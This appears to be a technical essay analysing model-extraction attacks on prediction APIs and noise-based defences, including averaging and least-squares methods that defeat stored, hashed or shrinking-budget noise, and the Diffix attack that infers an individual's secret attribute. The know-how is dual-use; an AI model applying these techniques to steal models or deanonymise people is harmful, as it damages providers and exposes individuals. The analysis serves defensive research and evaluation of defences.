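The errors in these coefficients have the covariance matrix σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. If the attacker keeps drawing inputs from the same mixture, XᵀX grows in proportion to N, so each coefficient's standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, even if no two inputs are equal.

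The earlier linear regression had an intercept of 1, weights of 1 and −1, and noise of σ = 0.484. The QPD attack sent three inputs 2,348 times each and recovered each weight with an error of 0.014. If the attacker instead spreads the same 7,044 queries evenly over the square from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the error is 0.020. Matching the QPD attack's error this way takes twice as many queries, which would cost about $1.41 at Amazon's old price.

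The attacker can avoid even this small penalty by sending 2,348 different inputs within a thousandth of (0, 0) and as many close to each of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The store finds no repeats, and the error is 0.014 again.

Attacks on labels can use near-repeats too. In the line search against BDPL, the query (0, 0.9375) has log-odds of 0.0625. An attacker can raise its first feature in 800 steps of one millionth each, which changes the log-odds by less than 0.001, so all 800 inputs have the same true label. BDPL decides independently whether to flip each label, and the majority is right about 98% of the time, just as it would be if BDPL didn't store its answers. The attack needs a service that accepts fractional values, but so does the line search in Zheng's experiments.

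Stored noise leaves almost no error in an attacker's copy of a linear model if the noise is drawn separately for each input and the copy is fitted to thousands of inputs. With stored noise, the service becomes a fixed function f(x) + g(x), where f is the model and g(x) is the noise stored for input x. Least squares recovers f plus the part of g that is linear in x, and separately drawn noise has almost no linear part over that many inputs. The provider could deliberately give g a large linear part, but it would then be selling a different linear model, which the attacker would copy.

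### Noise computed from the query

A service can repeat its noise without a growing store by hashing each query and using the result to seed a random number generator, which then produces the same noise each time. *MemGuard* (2019), a defence that hides whether a record was in a classifier's training data, also rounds every feature before computing the hash, so a slightly altered query usually gets the same random choice as the original.

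Giving nearby inputs the same noise is dangerous for a regression service if the prediction still uses the exact input. Suppose the service rounds features to one decimal when it computes the noise. The inputs (0.52, 0.50) and (0.54, 0.50) both round to (0.5, 0.5), so they share the same noise, say 0.31. The model's exact predictions are 1.02 and 1.04, and the customer receives 1.33 and 1.35. Subtracting one from the other cancels the noise, which would have taken thousands of queries to average away, and leaves 0.02. Dividing that by the difference between the inputs gives the first weight, 1, exactly. A third query gives the second weight.

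Labels have a similar problem. If the service flips either all or none of the labels for inputs that round to the same point, the label still changes where the decision boundary runs between those inputs, so a line search can find the boundary.

The provider can avoid this by also rounding the input before the model processes it. Customers then get a prediction for someone slightly different from their applicant, but an attacker can avoid that error by sending inputs that are already rounded. Rounding does, however, limit the number of different answers. Two features that run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 allow only 121 inputs, each with one draw of noise, so an attacker who has collected all 121 answers can't learn anything more. The table shows the smallest error in a weight that least squares can reach on such a grid with σ = 0.484.

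| Features | Possible inputs | Smallest error in a weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 121 | 0.139 |
| 3 | 1,331 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 14,641 | 0.013 |
| 8 | 214,358,881 | 0.0001 |

With two features, this is a real limit on the attack. With four, the attacker can do slightly better than the 7,044 queries of the QPD example, and the diabetes model that Tramèr's team extracted has eight features. Coarser rounding would reduce the number of inputs but make the predictions worse.

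### Sticky noise in databases

Databases provide the best-tested case of noise that repeats. Diffix, a commercial system from Aircloak, sits between an analyst and a database and adds "sticky noise" to counts. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2019) describes the design. Each condition in a query, such as "age = 37", adds two noise terms, each with a standard deviation of 1. One depends on a hash of the condition's text combined with a secret string. The other also depends on the list of people who match the whole query. A count with three conditions therefore has noise with a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4. The same question always gets the same answer, so Aircloak let analysts ask as many questions as they liked.

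Gadotti's team got new noise by changing the wording. Adding "age ≥ 15" to a query that already contains "age = 23" doesn't change who matches, but it brings in another condition and with it new noise. They used such dummy conditions to learn a secret about one person, say Bob, of whom they already knew several attributes:

1. Ask for the number of people who share some of Bob's known attributes and don't have the secret attribute.
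2. Ask the same question again, but exclude anyone who matches Bob on one further attribute. If Bob is the only such person, the two groups can differ only by him.
3. Subtract the second answer from the first, and repeat both questions with other dummy conditions.

If Bob has the secret attribute, he is in neither group, so the groups are identical. Nearly all the noise then cancels, and the difference is the same for every dummy condition apart from rounding. If he doesn't have the attribute, he is in one group only, so the noise differs and the difference varies across dummy conditions. The attacker infers whether Bob has the attribute from how much the differences vary. On real-world datasets, a version of the attack limited to 32 queries per person could target 55.4% of the people and was correct for 91.7% of those it targeted.

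Aircloak had replied to an earlier version of the attack that its requirements are rarely met in real datasets. Gadotti and colleagues answered with the version described here, which checks whether its requirements are met before guessing. They also doubt that Diffix could filter out dummy conditions, because testing every condition would be slow and removing one would reveal something about the data. For example, if the system always drops "age ≠ 15", nobody in the database is 15. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) had described the general difficulty that, in a rich enough query language, no program can always decide whether two queries mean the same thing.

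A system can instead tie its noise to the set of people a query counts, however the query is worded. The Australian Bureau of Statistics does this in TableBuilder, its online tool for census tables, which adds the same noise to any two queries that match the same people. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) describes an attack that removes this noise too, by averaging the results of different queries that must have the same true answer. For instance, the number of women in a town equals the number of women under 40 plus the number aged 40 or over, and also the number born in Australia plus the number born abroad. Each split brings new noise, and the average of the sums over many splits approaches the true count.

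A regression service is easier to attack than either system because the attacker doesn't have to look for equivalent queries. For a model with n features, any n + 1 independent answers determine every other answer. Even a perfect detector of equivalent queries therefore wouldn't stop an attacker from using least squares.

Among attacks on Diffix, the one in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2018) comes closest to least squares. Cohen and Nissim asked for counts over many random groups of people and treated each noisy count as an approximate linear equation in the people's secret bits. They solved the resulting system to reconstruct the secret column. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) writes such a system as As ≈ z, where s is the list of secrets. It has the same form as the attacker's system Xθ ≈ y, with secrets in place of coefficients.

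Aircloak responded by restricting the functions that Cohen and Nissim had used to pick their groups. *Diffix Elm* (2022) describes a later version of the system that doesn't let an analyst specify which people a count includes. A prediction service can't fully copy this remedy, because a lender must be able to submit its own applicants.

### Drawing a new model for each query

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' defence answers each query with a new linear classifier drawn from a bell-shaped distribution around an average classifier. It withstood the active learning algorithms that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried, but not passive learning.

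The passive method that succeeded is very simple. The attacker draws random points on a sphere, asks for their labels (+1 or −1), multiplies each point by its label and adds up the results:

v = y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₘxₘ

The direction of v estimates the average classifier's weights, μ. A classifier drawn for the query x gives it a score that varies symmetrically around μ·x, so the label matches the average classifier's more than half the time. The sum therefore tends to include points on the positive side of the boundary unchanged and points on the negative side with their signs flipped. Both push v towards μ, while the components perpendicular to μ cancel. Most random points lie far enough from the boundary for their labels to carry some information. Storing the answers would make no difference, because the points never repeat.

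The defence still made extraction much more expensive. Chandrasekaran's team needed up to 10,000 queries, which cost $1 at Amazon's price, to reduce the geometric error to about 0.1, and about ten million queries, or $1,000, to reduce it to 0.001. With exact labels, 900 queries had been enough for an error of 0.0001. A rough copy therefore still costs little, but an attacker who needs a precise one may spend less by paying for predictions.

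### What averaging requires

Yan and colleagues attribute the QPD attack's success to noise that has the same distribution in every answer, and conclude that "we need to generate uncorrelated noises". But averaging works best on uncorrelated noise, and it doesn't require the noise to be identically distributed.

Suppose that r answers to one query have independent errors with mean zero and standard deviations σ₁, σ₂, …, σᵣ. The variance of their plain average is

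(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²)/r²

If none of the standard deviations exceeds some limit s, the variance of the average is at most s²/r, which goes to zero as r grows. The average still converges if the provider varies the standard deviation within that limit, in any pattern or even at random.

Giving up the mean of zero doesn't help much either, since a constant shift affects only the intercept. *bioETH-Beacon* (2026), a system for counting queries on genetic data, adds a whole number that is never negative and is zero with probability 1/B. The attacker repeats the query k times and keeps the smallest answer, which is exact if any of the draws was zero. This happens with probability

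1 − (1 − 1/B)ᵏ

Twenty repeats are enough 72% of the time when B = 16. The paper recommends combining the noise with rate limits, stored answers, or a mechanism that accounts for composition.

When the amount of noise varies, the attacker can do better than a plain average by giving the more precise answers more weight. Let the weights be c₁, …, cᵣ, with a sum of 1, so that the weighted average still has the right mean. Its variance is the sum of cᵢ²σᵢ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

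1 = (Σ cᵢσᵢ · 1/σᵢ)² ≤ (Σ cᵢ²σᵢ²) · (Σ 1/σᵢ²)

so the variance can't be smaller than

1/Σ(1/σᵢ²)

The attacker reaches this minimum by making each weight proportional to 1/σᵢ². For example, if three answers have standard deviations of 1, 1 and 10, their plain average has an error of 3.4, which is worse than using the first answer alone. The weighted average has an error of 0.71. With these weights, a very noisy answer reduces the error only slightly but never increases it.

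To choose these weights, the attacker needs only the ratios of the σᵢ, because a common factor cancels. A published rule for setting the noise would give these ratios. Without one, the attacker can estimate them from the scatter of the answers. If the noise only increases, the attacker can instead drop the later answers.

### When the error has a floor

For the Gaussian mechanism, σᵢ equals κΔ/εᵢ, where Δ is the sensitivity and κ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)). Substituting this into the formula for the variance gives the smallest error that a weighted average can reach:

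κΔ/√(Σεᵢ²)

With a fixed budget, the sum is rε² and the formula reduces to σ/√r. The error has a floor above zero only if the sum of the squared budgets stays bounded as the service gives more answers. If the budgets follow a power of i, they have to shrink faster than 1/√i, so the noise has to grow faster than the square root of the number of answers.

The next table compares five rules that all start with a budget of 1. The fourth is Yan's team's rule from the earlier example, with no recorded leakage. The fifth doubles the noise every time. *RAPPOR* mentions exponentially growing noise and ending the collection as ways to protect a value that keeps changing.

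| Budget of the i-th answer | Sum of squared budgets | Lowest error, relative to the first answer's | Noise in the 20th answer, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 0 | 1 |
| 1/√i | no limit | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1/i | 1.64 | 78% | 20 |
| 0.85^(i−1) | 3.60 | 53% | 22 |
| 0.5^(i−1) | 1.33 | 87% | 524,288 |

The second rule sets no floor on the error, but it slows the attacker greatly. After a million answers, the error is still 26% of what it was after the first. The third rule sets a floor even though its budgets add up to an unlimited total, so a floor doesn't require a finite total budget. A finite total does guarantee a floor, because the squared budgets then also have a finite sum.

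The rule of Yan's team does limit how far averaging can reduce the error. Whatever their monitor records, no answer in the example has a budget above 1 and the budgets add up to at most 6.67, so the sum of their squares can't exceed 6.67 either. The error therefore never falls below 39% of the first answer's. For the linear regression with σ = 0.484, suppose an attacker sends (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in turn while the monitor records no leakage. The errors in the two weights never fall below 0.59 and 0.65, however long the attack lasts. The weights are 1 and −1, so the attacker learns little more than their signs.

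The floor on the attacker's error holds only if one budget covers all of the attacker's queries. If each customer has a separate budget, an attacker with 1,000 accounts can combine the results and reduce the error in the first weight from 0.59 to 0.019. If all customers share one budget, each honest customer's queries leave less of it for the others. Yan and colleagues expect their monitor to help against colluding customers, but they consider collusion a service design issue rather than the main problem of their paper.

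Their main test applied the shrinking budget to BDPL. A label that BDPL flips with probability ρ carries about as much information as (1 − 2ρ)² exact labels. Under BDPL's flipping formula, this quantity equals (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is never more than ε/2, so the total information depends on Σεᵢ rather than Σεᵢ². Yan's team set the total budget to 1, so all the answers from the noisy zone together carry at most half as much information as one exact label, which is too little for voting inside the zone to work.

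But labels outside the zone stay exact. For a linear model, the earlier scan with 400 distinct inputs still finds the boundary, because a smaller budget doesn't move the edges of the zone. The reported extraction rate of 50–60% may therefore be due in large part to an attacker that didn't use the exact labels well.

### The High-Dimensional Gaussian mechanism

The High-Dimensional Gaussian mechanism (HDG) of Li and colleagues has no such floor, because its utility constraint caps the error in the answers. This also caps the variance, which is enough for averaging to work. Any service that promises every customer a fixed level of accuracy and adds new, independent noise to each answer has the same problem.

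HDG adds noise to both the query and the answer, but in a linear regression both add only mean-zero errors to the result. In the earlier example, these errors had a combined standard deviation of 0.17, which averaging 1,000 repeats would reduce to 0.0055. The input noise also doesn't bias the weights in a least-squares linear fit, because the attacker knows x exactly and the service adds the error afterwards (Berkson error). Input errors pull estimated weights towards zero in the more usual case, where the recorded value is the true one plus an error.

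The published results look very different from this calculation. The answers for linear regression had a mean squared error of at most about 0.45, while the extracted copy's was above 15. If the noise in the answers has a variance of v, a least-squares fit to N varied queries has an average squared error of about

(n + 1)v/N

on inputs like those queried. For a model with 100 features, 20,000 queries and v = 0.45, this is 0.0023, thousands of times less than the copy's reported error.

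A similar calculation quantifies the earlier doubt about the logistic results. Symmetric noise on the query adds symmetric noise to the log-odds, so a label is still right more often than wrong. If the service flips 14% of labels evenly, in line with its reported accuracy of 86%, each noisy label is equivalent to about 0.52 exact ones. 20,000 noisy labels would then be equivalent to more than 10,000 exact labels, which should let an attacker produce a copy that agrees with the service far more often than the reported 50%.

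These figures suggest that the attack HDG withstood was weak. Li's team had their attacker solve n + 1 equations instead of fitting a regression to all the answers. The reported averages suggest that a regression would have succeeded, but no experiment confirms this. Because HDG sets budgets group by group, the averages could hide much larger noise in the groups that contained the attacker's queries. This seems less likely given that HDG assigns queries to groups at random and caps the error in every group.

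The later scheme of Li and colleagues, which adds the noise to the coefficients, is open to the same attack. If the service draws fresh noise of standard deviation s for every coefficient and every query, the answer to x has a variance of

s²(1 + x₁² + … + xₙ²)

which is at most (n + 1)s² when the features run from 0 to 1. The noise has mean zero and bounded variance, so weighted least squares removes it. This is compatible with the group's own claim, which is only that the attack takes more queries.

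Researchers still commonly test defences only against attackers who ignore them. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* proves a lower bound on the attacker's expected error, but only for attackers who treat the perturbed decisions as if they were optimal. It leaves attackers who explicitly model the defence to future work.

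## How much noise is enough, and what it costs honest users

A provider who expects attackers to average can work backwards from the error it wants their copies to have. Suppose an attacker may send N queries to a linear regression with d features, and divides them evenly among d + 1 well-placed inputs. By the σ/√r law, the average answer to each input is then off by σ√((d + 1)/N). To hold this error at τ, the provider needs noise in every answer with a standard deviation of

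σ = τ√(N/(d + 1))

Suppose a model has 20 features and its answers run from about −1 to 1. An attacker has 21,000 queries, and the target error is τ = 0.1. The attacker gets 1,000 answers for each of the 21 inputs, so σ = 0.1 × √1,000 ≈ 3.2, about three times the largest answer. With Gaussian noise, a customer whose true answer is 1 would receive a negative number 38% of the time. Even with this much noise, the attacker's error would be only 5% of the model's range.

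If the features run from −1 to 1, an attacker who sends each of 24 chosen inputs 875 times can build a copy whose typical error is at most 0.1 on every prediction, including those for inputs the attacker never sent.

Dividing both sides of the formula by σ compares the copy with the service:

τ/σ = √((d + 1)/N)

Once the attacker has sent more than d + 1 queries, the copy is more accurate than the answers used to build it, whatever noise level the provider picks.

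Honest customers can do the same calculation. A lender that has bought 2,100 answers with σ = 3.2 can fit a regression to them and use it to make predictions for the same applicants with a typical error of 0.32. Heavy noise therefore gives large customers a good reason to extract the model, even if they only want the predictions they have already paid for.

### Ways to spend a fixed privacy budget

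Differential privacy sets σ indirectly, through a total budget E and a rule for dividing it among the answers. This example again uses 20 features and 21,000 queries, with a total budget of E = 1 and Laplace noise. In it, one training record can change any answer by at most 0.001, so the noise on an answer with budget ε has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.001/ε.

Under basic composition, splitting the budget equally leaves 1/21,000 for each answer, and the noise is about 30. The noise scales the same way in the method van der Maaten tested for a linear model's scores. Planning for twice as many answers doubles the noise, and training on twice as many records halves it.

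Advanced composition allows a budget of 0.00129 per answer, 27 times as much, if the provider accepts an extra failure probability of one in a million. This reduces the noise to 1.1. For fewer than about 29 answers, however, the plain sum gives less noise, and van der Maaten always uses whichever method gives less.

The provider can also add less noise to early answers, for instance by using 1% of the remaining privacy budget on each answer. The leakage-driven rule of Yan's team behaves like this when its monitor records nothing. The noise is 0.14 on the first answer and reaches 1 by the 196th.

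Finally, the provider can give each answer a privacy budget of 0.01 and close the service after 100 answers. *A Predictive Differentially-Private Mechanism for Mobility Traces* (2013) describes the same dilemma for a system that reports a person's movements. When the data are hard to predict, a fixed overall limit forces the system either to add more noise to each report or to stop early.

The table assumes that the attacker takes every answer and weights it by its precision. (For the equal shares, a method suited to Laplace noise, such as the median, would cut the error by up to 30% more.)

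| Rule | Noise for the first customer | Noise for the 21,000th | Attacker's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, basic composition | 30 | 30 | 0.94 |
| Equal shares, advanced composition | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.035 |
| 1% of the remaining budget each time | 0.14 | no usable answer | 0.091 |
| 0.01 each, then stop | 0.14 | no answer | 0.065 |
| One noisy model for everyone | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The first rule defeats the attacker, who could do about as well by guessing 0 every time. But customers would also do far better by guessing 0 every time than by using the answers they bought. The third and fourth rules serve the first hundred or so customers well and nearly 21,000 others badly or not at all.

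Advanced composition would let the service that stops give 349 answers instead of 100, at the same noise of 0.14. The attacker's error would then be 0.035, the same as with equal shares. The errors match because, for small budgets, advanced composition in effect limits the sum of the squared budgets, which also determines the attacker's error. With Gaussian noise and exact accounting, the way the provider divides the budget affects which customers get the noise, but not the error of an attacker who takes all the answers. At E = 1 and δ = 0.000001, that error is 0.019.

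In the last row of the table, the provider queries its own model on 24 well-placed inputs, adds noise to the answers once, fits a regression to them and sells predictions from the regression. By the post-processing property, selling more predictions uses no more privacy budget. Anyone can extract the noisy model with 21 queries, and the copy then differs from the original by about 0.03, as does every answer the service sells. Adding fresh noise to every answer under advanced composition leaves the attacker with nearly the same error, but makes the customers' error about 35 times as large. A provider who wants to protect the training records of a linear model therefore gains little from fresh noise in every answer.

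### One budget per account or one for the service

All these figures assume a single budget for the whole service. A provider could instead give each account its own budget, so that every customer gets 100 good answers. Dwork and Feldman think protecting single predictions suits services where each user asks few questions and users don't share the answers.

An attacker with several accounts pools the answers from all of them. With 1,000 accounts and 100 answers each, the error falls from 0.065 to 0.002, and the total privacy budget under basic composition rises from 1 to 1,000. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue against detectors that because a provider can't rule out collusion, it has to count all customers' queries together, which causes false alarms and eventually shuts the service down.

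A single budget shared by everyone has the opposite weakness, because strangers can use it up. At Amazon's old price of $0.0001 per query, a rival could spend one cent to shut down the service that stops after 100 answers. Under the 1% rule, 500 queries costing five cents in total would leave 0.7% of the budget and raise the noise for the next customer from 0.14 to about 21.

*Big Bird* (2025) addresses this problem in Attribution, an interface that lets websites measure their advertising while limiting what they learn about each user. Separate privacy budgets for each website don't account for information that leaks from one to another, so the system also needs a global budget. But any web domain can call the interface, so someone who controls many domains can use up users' global budgets and block honest measurement. *Big Bird* relies on the global budget for privacy and keeps the separate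 budgets only to protect the usefulness of the service.

A prediction service could copy this arrangement by limiting each account to, say, 5% of the shared budget. An attacker would then need 20 accounts to drain it. The amount of protection depends on how difficult identity checks and deposits make it to open 20 accounts, not on the noise.

Wang and colleagues use a detector to flag suspicious accounts and add noise only to those accounts' answers. Everyone else gets exact answers. A customer flagged by mistake can keep three quarters of the model's accuracy instead of losing the account. This design makes sense for the large networks they study, where an attacker needs thousands of queries. Here the attacker needs only 21, and would have the exact coefficients before a detector had much evidence.

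### Noise on numbers or on labels

Repeated queries removed noise from scores more effectively than from labels, at least in experiments by Wang's team. The team added noise to an image classifier's scores until its accuracy fell from 64% to about 47%, then trained copies on its answers. A copy trained on full scores was 50.0% accurate with one query per image and 60.4% with 16, almost matching the 60.5% reached without any defence. A copy trained on labels alone was 44.9% accurate with one query per image and only 56.0% with 64.

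How much noise harms honest customers depends on whether the service returns scores or only labels. A little noise on the scores often leaves the most likely class unchanged, so customers who read only the label notice nothing. A service that returns only labels can add noise only by returning some wrong labels.

For linear classifiers, *Model Privacy* proves that flipping labels independently, at a rate below one half, is "essentially equivalent" to no defence. With or without flipping, the copy's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of queries n grows. The noise can still increase the number of queries an attacker needs, by a factor of about 200 at BDPL's main setting.

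The choice also depends on how customers use the predictions. A lender that sets interest rates by risk needs the risk score and can't use a service that hides it. Labels are enough for a lender that only accepts or rejects applications, but it will then decide some applications on a wrong label.

### Who bears the errors

Suppose the lender approves everyone whose score is above a cut-off. The next table shows how often Laplace noise puts an applicant on the wrong side, depending on how far the true score is from the cut-off.

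| Noise (standard deviation) | 0.1 away | 0.5 away | 1 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 18% | 0.3% | 0.002% |
| 1.1 | 44% | 26% | 14% |
| 30 | 49.8% | 48.8% | 47.7% |

With modest noise, nearly all the wrong decisions fall on borderline applicants, although the service adds noise to every query in the same way. The errors spread evenly only when the noise is heavy enough to ruin the service. Wang and colleagues measured this effect at a noise setting that kept three quarters of the models' accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, noise changed 39.1% of all answers, but 59.8% of answers to the fifth of questions where the model was least certain. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the shares were 42.6% and 72.8%.

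BDPL deliberately concentrates errors near the decision boundary. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants fall in its noisy zone. At BDPL's main setting, the noise gives about 46 of them the wrong label and doesn't affect the other 900. Flipping labels at random with a rate of 4.65% would cause the same number of errors and spread them fairly across clear and doubtful cases. But it would give up nearly all the protection, because an attacker would need only about 22% more labels than with exact answers.

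Errors near a decision boundary arguably do the least harm. In *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization*, the service perturbs a decision only when the predicted costs are close to the point where another decision would become optimal. The two decisions are worth almost the same there, so returning the wrong one loses little. The paper proves an upper bound on the expected loss proportional to the width of the noisy region, so halving the width halves the bound.

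A wrong decision on a borderline loan costs the lender little, because it expects about the same profit from granting the loan as from refusing it, but the decision may matter a great deal to the applicant. The usual measures, such as average accuracy, don't capture this difference. Yan and colleagues, for instance, report that the service protected by their shrinking privacy budget stayed between about 84% and 96% accurate, depending on the settings. If most of the errors are in borderline cases, a service that is 96% accurate on average could still be close to a coin toss for the people in that group.

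### Measuring the trade-off

Xian and colleagues plot each pairing of a defence and an attack as a point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows how accurate the customers' answers are, and the vertical axis shows how closely the attacker's copy matches the target. A set of these points is an adversary-benignity curve. On the 45° line through the origin, the copy is as good as the service. A provider wants to be below the line, where customers do better than the attacker.

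The same kind of defence can leave the attacker's copy more accurate or less accurate than the answers customers receive. In one example, a service runs a linear classifier with three features and distorts its score with a sine wave before returning the label. When the attacker drew queries evenly from both sides of the boundary, customers got 86% correct answers and the copy matched the target on 92% of inputs. In a second case, the wave was gentler and the attacker's queries returned far more of one label than the other. Customers then got 98% correct answers, and the copy matched on 90% of inputs. Both the wave and the queries changed, so the example doesn't separate their effects, but it shows why a defence has no single score that holds in every case.

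Xian's team treat the contest as a nested optimisation to find good strategies for both sides. The attacker picks the queries, the server picks the defence from a fixed list that hurts the attacker most, and the attacker then trains the best copy it can. When the task was to tell handwritten 2s from 8s, nearly all the resulting points lay above the 45° line. This is little evidence about defences in general, because the attacker chose its queries knowing the list of defences, though a provider should expect a serious attacker to do the same.

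This optimisation also had the server maximise the copy's error with no penalty for harming its customers. In the test with a linear classifier, the server chose one of 48 defences, and Xian and colleagues suggest that this was simply the one that flips the most labels. Any useful version needs a limit on the harm to honest users.

*Model Privacy* sets such a limit by fixing U, the mean squared error in customers' answers. In one of its regression tests, the target was the curve (2x − 1)², and the attacker fitted polynomials of various degrees and used a standard criterion to choose among them. U was 0.25, so the distortion was about as large as the signal. Without a defence, 20 queries were enough for a perfect copy. Independent noise gave little protection, and correlated noise gave somewhat more.

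Order Disguise was the only defence that damaged the copy more than the answers, and it is the clearest example in this literature of a regression defence doing so. It adds a distortion that follows a polynomial of higher degree, so the attacker's criterion for choosing the degree picks one that is too high. The copy is then badly wrong between and beyond the queried points, which is a real improvement over random noise.

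This defense depends on how the attacker fits the copy, though. The provider has to know that the attacker will let the data choose the degree, and has to see the queries together before answering any of them. An attacker who knows that the target is quadratic can restrict the fit to quadratics. The copy's mean squared error from the distortion then can't exceed U at the queried points, so the defense no longer makes the copy's error larger than the service's own.

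A second regression test used 50 queries and 40 features, only 15 of which had any weight. The attacker used methods that pick out relevant features, such as the LASSO, which pushes small weights to zero. The most effective defence moved the answers towards what the irrelevant features would have predicted, which led the attacker to select the wrong features. This defence also exploits a particular fitting method, so the provider needs to guess which one the attacker uses.

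### When noise can pay

The first formula also shows how many queries a provider can allow. If customers tolerate noise of σ and the copy's error must stay above τ, the limit is

N = (d + 1)(σ/τ)²

Suppose customers accept an error of 0.1 and the provider wants to keep the error of any copy from falling below 0.05. The service can then give 84 answers in total if the model has 20 features, or 4,004 if it has 1,000. Exact answers would reveal the larger model completely after 1,001 queries, so noise lets the provider quadruple a query cap that it needs anyway. If the provider accepts copies with an error of 0.01, ten times as accurate as the answers, the limits rise to 2,100 and 100,100.

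Noise can therefore be worthwhile for a model with many features and customers who each need few answers, provided that the cap covers accounts working together. A hospital network that sells a few hundred risk scores a year from a model with thousands of inputs might qualify. However, having many features offers less protection if most of the weights are zero, because an attacker who suspects this can use the LASSO and will usually need far fewer queries than the formula gives.

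Noise does less harm to customers who don't need precise individual answers. If each score has independent noise with σ = 3.2, a bank can still estimate the average score of 1,000 borrowers to within about 0.1, but the individual scores are too noisy to use for deciding on each loan separately.

The attacker's need for precision matters just as much. A rival lender that wants to match interest rates to a tenth of a percentage point has to average away nearly all the noise and may find it cheaper to buy the predictions. A spammer who only wants to know which words count as suspicious can stop once the signs of the largest weights are clear.
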